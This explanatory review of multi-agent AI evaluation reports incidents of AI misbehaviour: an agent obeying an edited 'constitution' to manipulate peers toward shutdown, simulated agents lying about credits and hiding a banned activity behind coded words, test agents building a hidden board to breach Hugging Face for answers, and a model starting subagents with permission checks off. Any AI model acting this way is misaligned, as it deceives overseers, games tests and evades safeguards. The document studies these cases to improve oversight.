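The other case shows more clearly how trouble can pass between agents. A researcher who did not own Ash persuaded it to write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit the text. He later added invented holidays with special rules, including an instruction to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused about half of these instructions at first, but followed all of them after the researcher reworded them. It sent Flux manipulative emails. It also gave the link to a third agent, Jarvis, without any instruction to do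 so from the researcher or in the document.

### What the case studies can support

Shapira and colleagues say that most safety evaluations cover single agents, even though people increasingly use agents in groups. They did not try to estimate how often agents fail, reasoning that one example is enough to prove a weakness, while proving that a system is robust takes a lot of evidence.

The paper also describes five attempts in which the agents did not fail as the researchers had expected. Eleven failures in sixteen cases is not a failure rate, because the researchers chose which attacks to try, changed them after a refusal and did not record every failure. Several people tried and failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one of them succeeded.

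Even the encouraging cases need checking against the agents' files. In one case, an agent refused a suspicious request and then, without prompting, warned a second agent that had agreed to it. The second agent said it would refuse such requests from then on, but the researchers could not find this rule in its memory, so it may have forgotten the rule.

### Moltbook

Ash also took part in Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, which reached 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks. Ash wiped its own email program while trying to protect a secret that a researcher had told it, then posted its version of events on Moltbook. The next day, people outside the laboratory told the team that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing the researcher's password, which she had made up and given to Ash herself.

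In this small incident, an agent with a different owner read a public post, drew a false conclusion and published an accusation. Closed tests seldom include such behavior. The incident does not show how common such accusations are, and the figure of 2.6 million helps little because it counts registered agents, which may never post. Papadopoulos and colleagues' search for self-spreading messages is better evidence about ordinary activity on the platform.

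### Emergence World

The American company Emergence built a simulated town to study agents over a longer period. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of the town, each with ten agents, that ran for 15 days. Four of the copies each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth used a mix of the four models.

The town has more than 40 places, live weather and news, and over 120 tools. Agents must earn energy or die. They can propose new laws at the town hall, and a proposal passes with 70% of the vote. The rules forbid theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the designers supplied tools for punching, stealing and burning buildings down.

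The table combines the offences counted in Emergence's own post with the lies that Akkil and colleagues confirmed from the town's records:

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Offences | Confirmed lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| All four models mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The totals are easy to misread because they don't account for how long the agents survived. The Grok agents committed 183 offences and all died within about four days, while the Gemini agents committed 683 in 15 days. Both groups averaged about 4.6 offences per agent per day. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no offences, but they also failed to do what they needed to survive, and all died within a week.

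The Claude agents committed no offences but told the most confirmed lies. Typically, an agent told several others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent some, when the town's ledger showed that it still had credits. Checking the ledger was necessary because a language model had first flagged possible deceptions, and only 12 of its 28 flags in the mixed town were confirmed. Some of the others were true reports of another agent's crime. The same audit found about 25 offers to buy votes among the Grok agents but only two completed deals in all five towns, so counting suspicious messages would have greatly overstated the corruption.

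### Did the Claude agents learn to steal?

Emergence argues that safe agents can pick up bad habits from their neighbours, because Claude agents in the mixed town turned to theft and intimidation. The paper reports three offences in 8,168 actions by the two Claude agents there, all committed by the same agent. Three offences in one run are weak evidence for a general claim about learning.

Differences between agents running the same model were much larger. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 offences that the paper counts in the mixed town, while a third committed three. The company's post gives 352 offences for that town. The two counts may come from different runs or follow different rules, so it helps to name the source when quoting either.

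Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and found the same broad pattern each time, but their figures come from one representative run per town. They make no statistical claims about which model is better. They also used small, cheap models, so the results do not cover the developers' strongest models.

Their data partly weaken the case for very long trials. The towns diverged within the first week, and two of the five populations were dead by then. A seven-day trial repeated twice would have shown most of the differences and given some idea of the effect of chance. The mixed town is the exception, because its offences levelled off only later.

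Emergence has a commercial stake in these questions because, according to Verdict, it builds agents and systems for coordinating them for businesses. Its post concludes that agents need formally verified safety architectures, but the experiment did not test any. Emergence has published its prompts and the logs of the representative runs, so outsiders can check the counts.

### The second Emergence World

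Emergence released a second experiment on 15 September 2026. It ran for 16 days in eight towns, seven with a single model each and one with a mixture. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. Press accounts differ on basic details such as the number of towns. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, counts seven, perhaps leaving out the mixed one.

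This time the researchers put the agents under stress, for instance with a false report that lawmakers were about to close their world. 24tv.ua's *Чат-боти створили власну мову й приховують свої розмови від спостерігачів*, which relays a Euronews story, describes a phishing test in which malicious instructions deceived ten agents. They leaked information, transferred money, damaged databases and drew in others, and the episode ended with the burning of the simulated central bank.

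Coverage focused on the agents' language rather than on offence counts. *Gli agenti IA si inventano un linguaggio e un gergo tutto loro* (2026), by the Italian news agency AGI, reports that observers found about 55% of messages hard to understand in the Gemini town, 50% in the GPT town and over 40% in the Claude town. The agents coined expressions such as "clean null", meaning a confirmed absence of any signal.

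Fernández de Lis (2026), in *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, presents this as a language the agents invented to keep humans out. AGI writes that the experiment does not show this intention, and cites a linguist who suggests that shorthand may simply save text. Saving text cannot be the whole explanation, because the Bulgarian article *Нова притеснителна симулация* reports that only the GPT-5.5 agents shortened their messages. The Gemini agents became wordier and used more jargon, and their town was the least intelligible.

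Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, finds the new expressions unsurprising. He has spent twenty years studying how groups settle on shared words, and has seen it happen in simple models, among people and among language models. He thinks the question is what a group can do once it has shared words.

One episode does look like concealment. Claude agents in a simulated town had found that contact with people outside the simulation helped their economy grow. After the researchers banned such contact, the agents stopped using the word "contact", switched to coded phrases and kept pursuing the same aim. Searching the logs for "contact" would therefore have suggested that the ban had worked.

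The agents used nearly 50 billion tokens, or roughly 40 million per agent per day. Twenty repetitions would take nearly a trillion, which helps to explain why such trials run each condition only once.

### Agents that met when they were supposed to be alone

The most serious evidence comes from tests in which the agents were not meant to interact. On 5 August 2026, at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI researchers revealed how their agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to cybersecurity tests they were taking. Anderson recounts that the agents had set up a hidden message board on a shared internal system to share methods that had worked. They began to call themselves a "swarm", and some reasoned that they should continue the attack because their peers were doing so. OpenAI once cleared the board without noticing what it was, and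 the agents eventually rebuilt it.

A day earlier, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had reported a similar problem with Anthropic's Mythos 5. During cybersecurity testing, the model pressed the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. Copies of the model in separate test runs also coordinated through public code repositories, and some used accounts that other copies had created.

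Researchers had warned about groups of agents before these reports, as the dates show:

| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Hammond and colleagues warn that groups of agents may develop dangerous abilities or goals that no member has |
| November 2025 | Anthropic discloses that a hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents |
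| February 2026 | Shapira and colleagues publish their case studies |
| 4 August 2026 | The AI Security Institute reports the coordination between Mythos 5 runs |
| 5 August 2026 | OpenAI describes the coordination behind the Hugging Face breach |
| 26 August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, publish an independent investigation of the breach |

In late August, Anderson found only two kinds of multi-agent evaluation in developers' system cards: Vending-Bench Arena and the basic team tests in the card for Claude Opus 5. Both were designed to test agents that had been put together on purpose, so neither could have detected agents in separate runs finding one another.

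Contact between runs also distorts benchmark scores, which are normally calculated as if the runs were independent. Suppose a model solves a task in 5% of attempts, and a tester makes 100 attempts one after another. With no contact, about five succeed. If the first successful agent leaves its method where every later agent finds and uses it, about 81 succeed on average, and the tester would report a success rate of about 81% instead of 5%.

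### How often, and why

The two reports show that capable agents can find one another and coordinate across runs that their testers believed were separate. Estimating how often this happens would require knowing how many comparable runs gave agents the opportunity without their taking it. OpenAI had also deliberately turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models that refused fewer requests involving hacking, so the breach is weak evidence of the rate among ordinary users' agents.

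Uneventful trials are also a poor guide to how often incidents happen. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), four agents worked towards a shared goal for more than a day while a fifth watched for cheating. The observer found none, and neither did people who reviewed a sample of the logs. But if agents cheated in one such session out of ten, there would still be a 90% chance of seeing no cheating in a single session.

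The causes of the Hugging Face breach are also uncertain. OpenAI believes that training agents to work as subagents under an orchestrator made them too willing to defer to other agents. Anderson suspects that the message board made the agents' misconduct worse, but points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The board may therefore have brought together agents that were already misbehaving, rather than causing them to misbehave. That could also explain why there is no sign of any agent trying to report or stop the others.

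Anderson also predicts that rogue groups will tend towards ambitious goals, because an agent with a modest goal has little need to recruit help. The breach only partly fits this prediction. The agents did seek each other out mainly when they were stuck, but the group only tried to get the answers to its test. This single case cannot show whether later groups would pursue more ambitious goals.

A controlled experiment could separate the explanations for the breach. Testers would give agents the same tasks in a sealed environment and show every agent a message board, whether or not it was looking for a way to cheat. Each agent would be randomly assigned a board that was empty, held neutral messages, or held messages from peers who were breaking the rules. If the agents cheated equally often in all three conditions, the board in the breach probably only brought together agents that would have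 cheated alone. If they cheated more after reading that their peers were cheating, the messages would be part of the cause, and testing each agent alone would underestimate the danger.

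## What the tests cover and what they leave out

Few published tests check for unplanned contact between agents like that in the Hugging Face breach. Nobody seems to have listed every multi-agent evaluation, but a 2025 survey and a 2026 review each classify part of the field. System cards show which of these tests developers run on their own models.

### Thirty-two papers

The 2025 survey was one person's project for a college class. The author searched Google Scholar for papers that combined "multi-agent" and "LLM" (large language model) with words such as "benchmark" or "evaluation", then used OpenAI's o1 model to screen the titles and abstracts of the first 500 results. The model picked out 85 papers. The author read those abstracts and some of the full papers, and kept 29. Two more papers came from references and one from colleagues, for a total of 32.

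The author sorted the papers by Hammond and colleagues' three failure modes, and a paper could count under more than one. Miscoordination appeared in 26 papers, conflict in about half and collusion in five. AvalonBench counted under all three because its players must work with their own side, defeat the other side and hide who their allies are.

All five collusion papers used party games. Two used Avalon, one Werewolf, and two word-guessing games such as Decrypto. The papers therefore measured the capability to collude, not the propensity.

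The survey left out at least one experiment on propensity, Fish and colleagues' 2024 study of GPT-4 sellers, perhaps because it is an economics experiment rather than a benchmark. Vending-Bench Arena and Anthropic's pricing game have since added more evidence on price-fixing. There still seems to be no test of whether agents would collude against the people supervising them without being instructed to.

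The survey also checked the papers against the dangers that AI developers name in their safety policies, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Three papers tested persuasion, one tested autonomy and one tested skill at AI research. None tested weapons or cyberattacks. The count for persuasion is generous because it includes deception in party games, and fooling a few players is very different from swaying a country's voters. The autonomy paper, the original Vending-Bench, is a borderline case because its agents run a single business together.

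Anthropic's 45 bug-hunting agents have since partly filled the gap on cyberattacks. The gap on AI research matters more than it did in 2025. METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, according to the blogger Zvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The survey had warned that the public tests would be inadequate if developers began to automate much of their research with groups of agents.

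The author proposed two tests to fill the gap on collusion. In one, a research engineer agent and a supervisor agent try out a method for making a model write unsafe code less often. Both are secretly instructed to report the opposite of what they find, and they succeed if they convince a neutral judge. In the other, an agent has to move its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, onto another agent's computers and get them running there.

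Both tests would measure capability, because the agents receive the harmful goal at the start. To measure propensity, a tester could drop the secret instruction and give the agents a reason to prefer one result, such as a project that continues only if the method works. The tester would then compare the agents' report with the true figures.

One person made all the survey's decisions, and nobody repeated the sorting. The author checked o1's screening on only the first 30 results and found no misses. But if ten of those papers were relevant and o1 missed one relevant paper in ten on average, the check would still have found no misses about 35% of the time. The search also covered few blog posts, where Anthropic and Andon Labs publish many of their results. The total of 32 is therefore probably too low. These weaknesses are less likely to explain the gap between 26 papers and five, because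 a few misfiled papers would not close it.

### What benchmarks measure when a group takes them

A test can involve many agents and still reveal little about how they work together. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, reviewed research on training groups of agents up to 4 May 2026. Zhang considered 116 records and kept 84, of which 18 were benchmarks, and judged the benchmarks on four dimensions:

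| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Whether the group finished the task | Share of tasks solved |
| Parallel efficiency | Whether working side by side saved time | One agent's time divided by the group's time |
| Collaboration quality | Whether messages were useful and debates reached a conclusion | Share of messages that repeat another message |
| Protocol overhead | What coordination cost, and how far errors and attacks spread | Share of tokens spent on messages and management |

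Suppose two five-agent teams each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, a job that would take one agent 40 minutes. Team A finishes in 10 minutes and uses 15% of its tokens on coordination, while Team B takes 40 minutes and uses 60%. A benchmark that reports only task success would rate the teams equal. On Zhang's other measures, Team A is four times as fast as one agent, and Team B is no faster despite having four more agents.

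Zhang found no open benchmark that covers all four dimensions. The review's table lists ten benchmarks built for single agents, most of which report only task success, and three built for groups. Of those three, MultiAgentBench reports task success and, in some scenarios, part of the efficiency and collaboration dimensions. TAMAS covers the spread of attacks. Kimi Swarm Bench belongs to the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has not opened it to outsiders.

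Zhang's judgement of TAMAS seems too strict, because the benchmark's 100 harmless tasks also measure whether the group can do its normal work. Counting them would not change the main finding. A bigger limitation is that Zhang chose the works by hand for a review of training methods, so the finding applies only to those 18 benchmarks. Zhang also did not measure how often a second reader would agree with the labels.

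Some newer tests come closer to full coverage. Anthropic's card for Opus 5, published two months after Zhang's cut-off date, reports scores, time saved, tokens and cost for the same runs. That covers the first two dimensions and part of the fourth. The card does not report how many of the agents' messages were redundant, or whether the agents settled disagreements well.

Run length is another gap. Moonshot AI reported that its Kimi K2.5 could direct up to 100 subagents through 1,500 steps, and that K2.6 could direct up to 300 through 4,000. Zhang found no open benchmark with runs of 4,000 steps. It is hard to tell which of thousands of steps caused a success or a failure, so a training method that works at 50 steps may break down at 500. Zhang recommends reporting separate scores for tasks of about ten, a hundred and a thousand steps, because a single average would hide such a breakdown.

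The four dimensions also rest on the assumption that cooperation is good. The colluding sellers in Anthropic's pricing game might well score highly on collaboration because they reached an agreement quickly, and the score would not reflect the harm to buyers. A benchmark that covered all four dimensions would therefore measure miscoordination thoroughly but could miss collusion. It would also reveal little about conflict, because its agents share a task.

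Security tests have a similar gap. Most published attacks in Zhang's review target the messages between agents or the output of their tools. Few target the orchestrator, for instance by giving it a false summary so that it starts the wrong subagent. Zhang found no publicly documented attacks in which an agent escapes its restrictions through the subagents it starts.

### Tests of groups in system cards

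On 26 August 2026, Anderson found only the Arena and the Opus 5 team tests in system cards. Whether he was right depends on what counts as a multi-agent evaluation. These four Anthropic cards all include a test with several agents:

| Model | Date of card | Test with several agents | Section on Vending-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Orchestrator and subagents searching for answers | Yes |
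| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Subagents searching the web | Yes |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | Teams of 5 and 10, and subagents, searching the web and rewriting programs | No |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Team of 5, and subagents, rewriting programs | No |

Anthropic published the Opus 4.5 card nine months before Anderson's statement, and the card's test of an orchestrator with subagents meets the usual definition of a multi-agent evaluation. Natural 20's *mythos 5 just got released* (2026) describes a similar test in the June card. Anderson probably overlooked these earlier tests. He might have meant to count only teams of equals, but the Opus 5 card, which he did count, tests both arrangements.

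The tests in all four cards are team tasks, which can reveal miscoordination but little else. Only the Arena gave developers evidence about conflict and collusion.

Anthropic may also be dropping the Arena from its cards. The Opus 4.5 card has a section on Vending-Bench 2, the version for one agent, and the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a section on Vending-Bench. The cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 have no such section. Opus 5 did play in the Arena, and colluded there, but Andon Labs published those results itself. The Opus 5 card has a section on how quickly a team of ten can search the web, but none on how the model treats competitors.

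In its September card, Anthropic reports that a team of five Fable 5.1 agents rewrote programs to a set standard twice as fast as one agent, while the arrangement with subagents reached the highest final score. When a safety filter stopped Fable 5.1, Opus 5 took over. This happened at least once in 72% of the runs but affected less than 1% of the agents' turns. Anthropic therefore advises readers to use the scores only to compare the arrangements with one another.

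Some evidence about groups in the same card comes from ordinary use rather than a test. While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found very rare cases in which the model started subagents with permission checks switched off. These checks limit what an agent may do without approval. Together with other attempts to get around safeguards, such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish a user's task each time. The program-writing test would not have revealed this behaviour because it scored only the finished programs, the time and the cost. This behaviour resembles the escape through subagents that Zhang found undocumented.

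The cards do include single-agent tests that bear on collusion. Anthropic ran the Subversion Strategy evaluation on Opus 4.5, and the later cards report SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. The results are reassuring only when models fail, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. As developers become less able to rely on models' lack of skill, they have more reason to test what groups of models tend to do.

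All the exceptions to Anderson's statement come from one company. For other developers, the evidence is his reading of their cards in August, before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Google released Gemini 4.

### Has growth been slow?

Nobody seems to have published a yearly count of new single-agent and multi-agent tests, so the claim that multi-agent testing has grown more slowly rests on indirect evidence.

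Multi-agent tests are a minority. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (2026) divides its subject into five parts: core agent abilities, tests for particular applications, tests of generalist agents, an analysis of what benchmarks measure, and tools for developers. None is about agents interacting with one another. Zhang's review is about groups of agents, but in its table, benchmarks built for single agents outnumber those built for groups by ten to three. Neither fact shows how fast either kind is growing.

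The number of multi-agent tests has grown quickly. GovSim and the Concordia contest date from 2024. MultiAgentBench, TAMAS, MAGPIE and Magentic Marketplace followed in 2025, and GT-HarmBench, AgentLeak, ACIArena and Emergence World in 2026. Yang and colleagues' 2026 review found 44 evaluations of security alone, more than the 32 papers that the 2025 survey found on all subjects. But the two searches used different methods and rules, so these counts can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

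Research on training groups of agents seems to be ahead of research on testing them. Zhang's review covers 84 works, including 42 methods that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Nearly all the works on its timeline appeared within 18 months. It lists only three benchmarks for groups. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because Zhang was looking for training methods and included benchmarks only where they helped to explain those methods. Still, a researcher who develops a new way to train a team may have to evaluate it on a benchmark meant for one agent.

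The strongest evidence that tests have grown slowly comes from comparing them with how agents are used. The largest team in the four system cards has ten agents, although a lead agent may start more. Anthropic's game-building groups had up to 80 agents working for 12 hours. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic used Fable 5.2 to coordinate more than 1,000 agents over eight days to build a prototype operating system.

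The comparison is limited because Anthropic chose the operating system project as a showcase, and most customers probably run much smaller groups. Many failures also appear in small groups. Anthropic produced sabotage with only three agents, and Fish and colleagues found high prices with two sellers. Size matters most for failures that appear only above a certain number of agents, such as the overloaded queue, because a test with ten agents cannot reveal a failure that starts at 200.

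### Coverage by kind of test

The table below describes typical tests of each kind. "Mixed developers" means that models from different companies interact in the same run, and the last column shows whether agents can join or leave during a run.

| Kind of test | Failure modes it can reveal | Agents in a run | Mixed developers | Duration | Agents can join or leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Conflict and miscoordination; collusion mostly where the rules call for it | 2 to 5 in most | Sometimes | One choice to 12 rounds | Rarely |
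| Unfamiliar partners | Miscoordination, conflict | 2 to 8 in most | Sometimes | One game | No |
| Team tasks | Miscoordination | 2 to 10 in most, up to 80 | Rarely | A few turns to 12 hours | Only when a lead agent starts subagents |
| Simulated markets | Conflict, collusion | 2 to 8 sellers; about 400 agents in Magentic Marketplace | Yes, in the Arena | Up to 300 rounds or a simulated year | No |
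| Security and privacy | Spread of attacks, leaks, some conflict | 2 to 7 in most | Rarely | One task | To a limited extent in 2 of 44 evaluations |
| Controlled experiments | Miscoordination, conflict, spread of ideas | 2 to 16 in most | Rarely | Up to 4 hours in most | No |
| Long trials | All three, if they happen to occur | 6 to 10 | Sometimes | 14 to 16 days | Partly |

Each column has at least one entry that looks adequate, but these entries are in different rows. The Arena has models from several developers, and Emergence World runs for 15 days. If a failure requires models from several developers, a long run and changing membership all at once, a tester will not find it by running the Arena and Emergence World separately. Suppose an agent from another company joins a team in its second week and edits the team's shared notes. The other agents have learned to trust the notes because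 every earlier entry came from a colleague. In the Arena no agent can join late, and in a short security test the team has no time to build that trust.

*Agents of Chaos* comes closest to combining all three conditions. It tested models from two developers over two weeks, but the same six agents took part throughout.

Some behaviour could fall outside every row of the table. Anderson expects that developers may start training agents in groups and rewarding each one for its share of the result. An agent could then gain by claiming credit for another agent's work, or by hiding its own so that others can't build on it. Team tasks usually give the whole group one score, so agents have no reason to do either. Testers could check for this by scoring each agent separately and comparing the contributions it claims with the shared code's record of who wrote what.

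## Technical reasons for slow growth

Testers who want to fill these gaps must choose which models to test together, and the number of possible groups grows much faster than the number of models. Long runs, noisy results and missing software add to the difficulty. Nobody seems to have measured how much each obstacle slows the field, but the size of several can be calculated.

### Counting the line-ups

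In a game with interchangeable seats, such as a fishing game in which every fisher has the same powers, one model may fill several seats, so a line-up is a list of how many seats each model gets. With m models and n seats, each line-up can be written as a row of n stars for the seats and m − 1 bars separating the models. The number of line-ups is therefore the number of ways to choose which n of the m + n − 1 positions hold stars, which is C(m + n − 1, n). Three models in two seats give six line-ups (AA, BB, CC, AB, AC and BC), and ten models in four seats give 715.

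When agents have different roles, such as planning and writing code, it also matters which model fills each role. With m models and n roles, there are mⁿ possible teams. *MALBO* (2025), a method for assigning models to roles, starts from this formula.

| Seats | Line-ups of ten models, identical seats | Line-ups of ten models, different seats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 55 | 100 |
| 4 | 715 | 10,000 |
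| 8 | 24,310 | 100,000,000 |

Testing ten models on a single-agent benchmark with 20 scenarios and five runs of each takes 1,000 runs. In a four-player game where a model can fill more than one seat, the same ten models form 715 line-ups if the seats are identical and 10,000 if they differ. Testing them all takes 71,500 or a million runs, respectively. The gap grows with each new model. An eleventh adds one test to the single-agent benchmark and 286 line-ups to the game with identical seats.

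Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) note in *AgentAtlas* that agents vary in scaffold, permitted tools and number of retries as well as in model. Three scaffolds for each of the ten models would make 30 agents, which could fill four identical seats in 40,920 ways if the same agent can take more than one seat.

In practice, researchers pick a few line-ups by hand. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) tested three of the 20 three-agent teams that four models could form. One team had three copies of Claude Opus, and another had Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second team is more varied, but its members may also be better or worse, so comparing the two teams cannot separate the effect of variety from that of ability. Separating them would also require a team of three GPT-5.4 agents and a team of three Gemini 2.5 Pro agents.

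### What one run costs

Testing many line-ups is manageable when runs are short, as in GT-HarmBench, where each agent makes a single choice. Long runs take much more compute. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) stopped each run of its original vending-machine test after 2,000 messages. Most runs still used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours, because the model reread up to 30,000 tokens of its history before every message. The current version uses two to four times as many tokens. An Andon Labs slide reproduced by AI Engineer (2026) lists Vending-Bench at 2,000 turns and the other benchmarks on it at 175 or fewer.

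Suppose four agents compete in one scenario as long as the original Vending-Bench, and each uses 25 million tokens. Five runs of each of the 715 line-ups would use about 358 billion tokens and cost about $358,000 at one dollar per million tokens. Five solo runs of each of the ten models would use 1.25 billion tokens and cost $1,250. The competitive runs would cost 286 times as much at any token price.

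Testers have to pay for several runs of each line-up because results vary too much between long runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average in the original test, at $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run ended with $476, less than the $500 it started with. In its shortest run, the agent acted as though a delivery had arrived when it had not. It decided to close the business, then tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept coming out of its account. In a test with four sellers, a breakdown like this would also change the other three agents' results, because they would have one fewer competitor.

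### Why eight agents are not eight observations

Adding agents to a run produces more results, but those results are connected because the agents have talked to one another and competed for the same resources. Five runs with eight agents each produce 40 results, but not 40 independent ones. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, uses the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of counting connected observations as if they were independent.

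Suppose that in each of five runs, either all eight sellers join a cartel or none does. The runs then provide only five yes-or-no events, so the margin of error for a rate near 50% is about 44 points either way. Treating the 40 sellers as independent would wrongly give a margin of about 15 points.

Results from agents in the same run are usually correlated but not identical. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 when agents in the same run are no more alike than agents from different runs, and 1 when all agents in a run give the same result. With k agents per run, the effective number of independent observations is the total number of agents across all runs divided by 1 + (k − 1)ρ.

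Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, estimated ρ for groups of eight copies of a Qwen model. The agents received short briefings on how to divide a budget, talked in pairs for 30 rounds and took a ten-question personality test before and after. In four sets of runs, ρ lay between −0.08 and 0.13. At ρ = 0.13, the divisor is 1 + 7 × 0.13 = 1.91, so 40 agents are equivalent to about 21 independent ones, and the correct error bars are 38% wider than the naive ones. At ρ = −0.08, the naive calculation does not understate the uncertainty.

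Zheng and colleagues conclude that each group counts as one observation, however many agents it contains. Their main result supports this less directly than the correlations do. Agents that had talked changed their personality answers by about 0.92 points more, summed over five traits, than agents that had only read the briefing. But agents that spent the same number of steps writing to themselves showed about three-quarters of this extra change, and the remaining difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14 in one scenario and 0.39 in the other). A change in the average also does not prove that agents depend on one another, since agents that never met could independently drift in the same direction.

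Treating each run as one data point is still the safe default, because a tester does not know in advance how strongly agents in the same run are correlated (ρ). This correlation is probably higher for outcomes that the agents share, such as whether a lake runs out of fish, than for their answers to a questionnaire on an unrelated topic. The statistical guide recommends reducing each run to one number and calculating the error bars from those numbers.

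Many experiments use few runs, which limits what a significance test can show. An exact permutation test relabels the runs in every possible way and counts how often the difference between two conditions is at least as large, in either direction, as the one observed. With three runs per condition, there are only 20 possible labellings. The original labelling and the one with the conditions swapped always count, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.10, even if every run in one condition beats every run in the other. With four runs per condition, the minimum is about 0.03.

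Curvo and colleagues used three runs per setting for their fishing experiments, and the published comparison of Emergence World's towns uses one representative run per town. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) shows that more runs are possible. It ran the same 30-day simulation of a Reddit-like forum 30 times with different random seeds, because earlier studies of this kind had relied on single runs.

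### When a ranking misleads

Most contests publish their results as a ranking, which can mislead even when there is plenty of data. Suppose model A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%, as in rock-paper-scissors with some luck. Each model wins 70% of its games against one rival and 30% against the other, so all three average 50%.

Now suppose someone enters a second copy of C, which wins half its games against the first. A has to face two opponents that usually beat it, while B faces two that it usually beats:

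| Model | Average win rate, three entrants | Average win rate, with a second copy of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 43% |
| B | 50% | 57% |
| C (each copy) | 50% | 50% |

B now leads, though no model has improved. A developer who wanted B to win could enter copies of C on purpose.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) showed that Elo ratings have the same weakness and reported a cycle among Go programs. One version of DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second beat a program called Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version in 60%. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

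Their remedy is Nash averaging, which treats evaluation as a game between two players who each choose a mixture of models to send into a match. The method finds the mixture that no other mixture can beat on average. If there are several, it takes the one that spreads its weight most evenly. It then rates every model by its results against that mixture. For the three models above, the mixture gives each a third. When the copy of C is added, A and B keep a third each, and C and its copy share the remaining third, so every model still scores 50%.

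Balduzzi and colleagues describe several limits of the rating method. The ratings are only as good as the selection of models and tasks in the data. The method also determines which opponents matter, although a tester may have good reasons to care more about some, such as those customers use most. Small changes in the results can also shift the ratings sharply. In one example, a tiny change moves a model from a tie for first place to a rating that gives it only an 18% chance of beating the leader.

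Nash averaging is also limited to two players with strictly opposed interests, which rules out most of the tests in this field. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to any number of players with mixed motives. An imagined mediator assigns models to all the seats at random, using known probabilities chosen so that each seat would lose as much as possible by insisting on a model of its own. A model's rating is the loss from insisting on it, so the best possible rating is zero. Marris and colleagues prove that adding exact copies leaves these ratings unchanged. Real entrants are more often near-copies, and *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that near-duplicate prompts increasingly skew Elo ratings, while a rating of this family changes only gradually.

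The calculation is efficient, but it requires a result for every line-up. Ten models in four different seats make 10,000 line-ups, so the better rating method doesn't reduce the amount of testing.

How much this matters depends on how common cycles are. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) reports cycles among language models playing board games. *Game Arena* (2026) reports none among eight models in 31,472 games of Werewolf, but samples of 1,000 games from the same data contained about two cycles each on average. Some cycles in small tournaments are therefore probably noise. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) also found in *Active Evaluation of General Agents* that Elo was consistently reliable in practice, despite its known theoretical flaws.

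The choice of games seems to be a bigger problem. *SocialGym* (2026) reports a tournament of ten models in 18 competitive games, which separated 38 of the 45 pairs of models with 95% confidence. In the games defined by a payoff table, the small model Gemma 3 4B came second and the larger Gemma 3 12B came last. The overall ranking mostly followed the six games with hidden roles, so a different selection of games would have produced a different order. Longer games also separated the models better. The standard deviation of their ratings was 26 points in single-round games and 89 in games with no fixed end, so the most informative games are also the most expensive to run.

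### Which agent caused the failure

When a group of agents fails a task, unlike when a single agent does, somebody has to work out which agent was responsible, and automatic methods are still poor at this. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested language models on records of failed runs, asking them to name the agent at fault and the step where the decisive mistake happened. Models that read the whole record at once named the right agent in 51% to 55% of cases but found the right step in at most 14%. Models that read the record step by step found the right step more often, in up to 26% of cases, but were worse at naming the agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a newer method that traces how an error travels from agent to agent. It is better than earlier methods at finding the step, but this remains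 much harder than finding the agent.

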